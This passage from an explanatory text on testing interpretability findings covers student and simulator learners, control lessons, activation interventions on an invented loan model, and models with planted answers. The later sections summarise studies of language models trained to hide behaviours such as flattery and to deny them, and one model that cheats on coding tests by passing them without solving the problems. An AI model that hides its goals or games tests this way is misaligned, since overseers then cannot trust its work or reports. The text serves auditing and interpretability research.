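| Causal intervention | No | Partly | Yes | Only with carefully chosen cases | The change disturbs the network in unrelated ways | Another part of the network does the same job |

Passing two tests is much stronger evidence than passing one only if the tests tend to make different mistakes. Suppose real findings are three times as likely as false ones to pass each of two tests. If the tests' errors are independent, passing both multiplies the odds that a finding is real by nine. But if hints about the task produce the same false positives in both, the odds rise only about threefold, as they would after one test. A student trained with explanations and a simulator that reads them share this weakness. Testing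 a feature's description and intervening on the feature have less in common, so they make a better pair.

### How strong the learner should be

A strong learner may do so well without the explanation that it has little left to gain, while a weak one may be unable to learn even a true finding. Changing the learner can therefore change the test's result. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the gain from Llama's most influential sentences fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. The gain from step-by-step reasoning fell less, from 24.0 points to 17.9.

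To interpret a small gain, researchers need to know how much the learner could have gained. They can estimate this by training another copy of it directly on a large number of the model's verdicts. Suppose the bank does this for three student networks, with these invented rates of agreement on new applications:

| Student | Before the lesson | After the lesson | After long direct training | Share of the possible gain |
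|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 58% | 59% | 61% | 1 of 3 points |
| Medium | 64% | 76% | 90% | 12 of 26 points |
| Large | 89% | 91% | 93% | 2 of 4 points |

The small student's result is almost no evidence against the finding, because that student could hardly learn the task. The large student gained only two points, but that was half the possible gain. The medium student is the best test because it had room to improve and the ability to do so. Its share of the possible gain is also the most reliable of the three, since an error of one point would change the small student's share by a third.

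The bank should choose students with a wide range of starting scores before seeing any results, and publish the results for every student. If it tried ten students and reported only the one that gained most, that gain could be due to chance. Reporting only the average of all ten could hide that an explanation helps weak learners but harms strong ones.

Trained networks can also help researchers decide which explanations to test on people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the same information that participants in a human study would see. The tasks included predicting a model's output and detecting faults in its training data. When one explanation gave the network a significantly higher score than another, people showed a similar gap. Chen and colleagues warn that smaller differences may not carry over to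 people.

Such a network can study thousands of examples, so its failure to learn from an explanation suggests that the explanation contains little usable information. Its success is weaker evidence that people could learn from the explanation, because they may find it too long or too complicated.

### Intervening on the finding

No learner's success can establish that a model uses a particular direction. Researchers have to change an input's score along the direction and see whether the output changes. If the concept vector *v* has length 1, they can give an application with activations *h* any score *s* by calculating

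*h*′ = *h* + (*s* − *v* · *h*)*v*

The loan researcher's vector, (0, 0.8, 0.6), has length 1. The application with activations (0.5, 2.0, 1.0) scored 2.2 along it, and another application scored 0.4. To give the first application the second one's score, the researcher subtracts 1.8 times the vector from its activations and gets (0.5, 0.56, −0.08). The later layers then compute a new probability of refusal from these activations.

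Swapping scores between well-chosen applicants can test the name of the finding as well as its use. If higher scores push the model towards refusing, the three possible names lead to different predictions for Ana (income 20,000, debt 15,000), Ben (60,000 and 15,000) and Carla (120,000 and 60,000).

| What the direction encodes | Ben is given Ana's score | Ben is given Carla's score |
|---|---|---|
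| Debt relative to income | Refusal more likely | Refusal more likely |
| Low income | Refusal more likely | Refusal less likely |
| Size of debt | No change | Refusal more likely |

Only "debt high relative to income" predicts that both swaps will make refusal more likely. The researcher would need to repeat the swaps with many applicants, and a name nobody had thought of might predict the same results.

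Interventions can mislead too. Lee, Liu and colleagues identify three common problems: changing a feature may affect several behaviours, the same change may have different effects on similar inputs, and several different features may all appear to control the same behaviour. In one of their examples, a feature linked to a model's refusals in chat did not generalise to ordinary web text.

The new activations may also be unlike any the network normally produces. In the loan example, the third activation became slightly negative. If that layer never produces negative numbers, the later layers are reacting to an input they never normally receive. Taking scores from real applications helps keep the changes realistic. Moving the activations equally far along random directions measures how much any disturbance of that size affects the output.

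Changing the input can also expose a misleading account of the activations. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked what goals people set for their channels on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma 3 27B looked up the goals of "xqc". A tool that describes activations in words produced phrases about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so fame seemed to explain the choice. However, "xqc" also appeared in the prompt as a default setting for an unrelated function. When the researchers changed that setting, Gemma stopped choosing xqc. Reading the tool's output had lowered a language model's estimate of the chance that this edit would matter, from 56% to 32%.

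### Models with a planted answer

Researchers can measure how often a test is right by building models for which they already know the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing facts in a language model. They made one copy treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

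A good measure of faithfulness should score the faithful explanation in each pair higher than the unfaithful one. Simulatability did so in only 0.5 to 7.7% of pairs, depending on the task and the model, far below Zaman and Srivastava's 50% baseline. Both explanations imply the answer "no", so a simulator will usually make the same prediction with either one. Zaman and Srivastava count these ties as failures, so the low rate doesn't mean that simulatability favoured unfaithful explanations. Four other measures also did badly with yes-or-no scores (0.4 to 28%) but much better with graded scores (43 to 82%).

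The low figures show that predicting the original output cannot distinguish between two explanations that imply the same output. A question such as "Is Rihanna a researcher?" could distinguish between them, and a fairer trial of simulatability would use such questions. Even the most reliable graded measure, which tracks how much a model's prediction changes when its reasoning is reworded, was significantly better than 50% in only five of eight comparisons.

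In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted whole behaviours instead of single facts. They trained Llama models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or arguing against AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

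With chat alone, one of the agent's guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models and not others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by almost four points. The most successful tool reached 58.0% without using activations. It had the model continue many pieces of text outside the chat format.

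The agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent a useful clue, features about the input and output formats of programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeatedly found that tools that produced relevant evidence did not always help the agent reach the right answer. A test that relied on this agent would have rejected some informative explanations.

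Researchers also need to check that the planted behaviour is really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and much more often than the control, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, so a tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may not be at fault.

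Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that the three tools that did not help predict natural behaviour had all helped in earlier tests on specially trained models. They suggest that narrow training leaves unusual content in a model's activations, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't belong in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, and it is hard to work out which part. Orgad and colleagues warn that results from simplified test models may not transfer to realistic ones.

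Neither Zaman and Srivastava nor Sheshadri and colleagues trained students on the explanations, so their results don't show how well student training detects a planted truth. Most planted behaviours would also be too coarse to test a claim about a direction, because the researchers know what the model does but not which activations are responsible. They would need to plant the mechanism as well, for example by building a loan model in which income and debt affect the verdict only through a known direction that encodes their ratio.

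With enough models of this kind, researchers could measure how often true and false findings pass, and use those rates to work out how much a successful lesson should raise their confidence. Suppose they teach students 50 findings that are true by construction and 50 that are false, and 35 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. If a new finding had a 30% chance of being real beforehand, passing the same test would raise that chance to 60%, provided the new model is similar enough to the planted ones.

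### The checks applied to the loan model

Suppose the bank's researchers use, as the student, a copy of the general-purpose model from which the bank built its loan model. Before the lesson, the student matches the loan model's decisions on 70% of new applications. The lesson consists of the applications that score highest along the researchers' direction, together with the loan model's decisions on them. After the lesson, the student matches the loan model on 84% of new applications, a raw gain of 14 points.

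Other copies take control lessons of the same length. All the numbers are invented.

| What the control student studied | Its gain | What remains of the 14 points | What the remainder supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan model's answers to unrelated customer enquiries | 2 | 12 | The student learned more than it would absorb from any of the teacher's outputs |
| Random applications with the loan model's verdicts | 6 | 8 | The choice of applications mattered |
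| Applications that score highest along a random direction, with the loan model's verdicts (average of 20 directions) | 9 | 5 | This direction chose better examples than a typical random direction |
| The original high-scoring applications, with verdicts from another bank's equally accurate model | 10 | 4 | The student learned something specific to this loan model |

The researchers should not subtract the gains from all four controls at once. Those gains add up to 27 points, more than the raw gain, because they overlap. For example, three of the lessons give the student practice at judging loans.

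Researchers should also compare the finding with each random direction, because an average can hide a few large gains. If none of the 20 random directions matched the finding's 14-point gain, a direction no better than the random ones would have had at most a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first.

The remainders of 5 and 4 points support different claims, and neither shows that the direction picked out something specific to this loan model. For that, the researchers need one more student, which studies the applications chosen by random directions with the other bank's verdicts. If it gains 7 points, the calculation is

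(14 − 10) − (9 − 7) = 2 points

The first bracket is the benefit of the loan model's own verdicts on the applications selected using the finding. The second is the same benefit for applications selected using random directions. With 2,000 test applications and independent errors, the standard error of the result is about 1.8 points, so the remaining 2 points could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need more test applications and several students for each lesson.

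They also repeat the main lesson with a student from an unrelated model family. This student gains 11 points from the finding's applications and 7 from those chosen by random directions, a difference of 4. The difference for the original student was 5, so the two networks' shared starting weights probably don't explain the advantage of this direction over random ones.

A simulator can test the written explanation separately. Suppose it predicts verdicts labelled only "A" or "B", and the explanation raises its accuracy from 62% to 80%, a gain of 18 points. An explanation that reveals only which label means refusal raises accuracy by 8 points, leaving 10 unaccounted for. The other bank's model's explanation of the same verdict raises it by 14, leaving 4. Those 4 points are evidence that the explanation describes something particular about this model's behaviour, but not that the behaviour is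 connected to the direction.

The researchers then take 500 applications that the model refused and lower their scores along the direction to a level typical of accepted applications. The probability of refusal falls by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 3 for equally large moves along random directions. The 18-point difference is good evidence that the model uses the direction, even though the result from the students was inconclusive. If swaps between applicants such as Ana, Ben and Carla also turned out as predicted, they would support the name given to the direction. If the intervention had changed the probability no more than random moves did, the high-scoring applications would still have been useful lessons about lending, but the claim about how the model reaches its verdicts would probably have been false.
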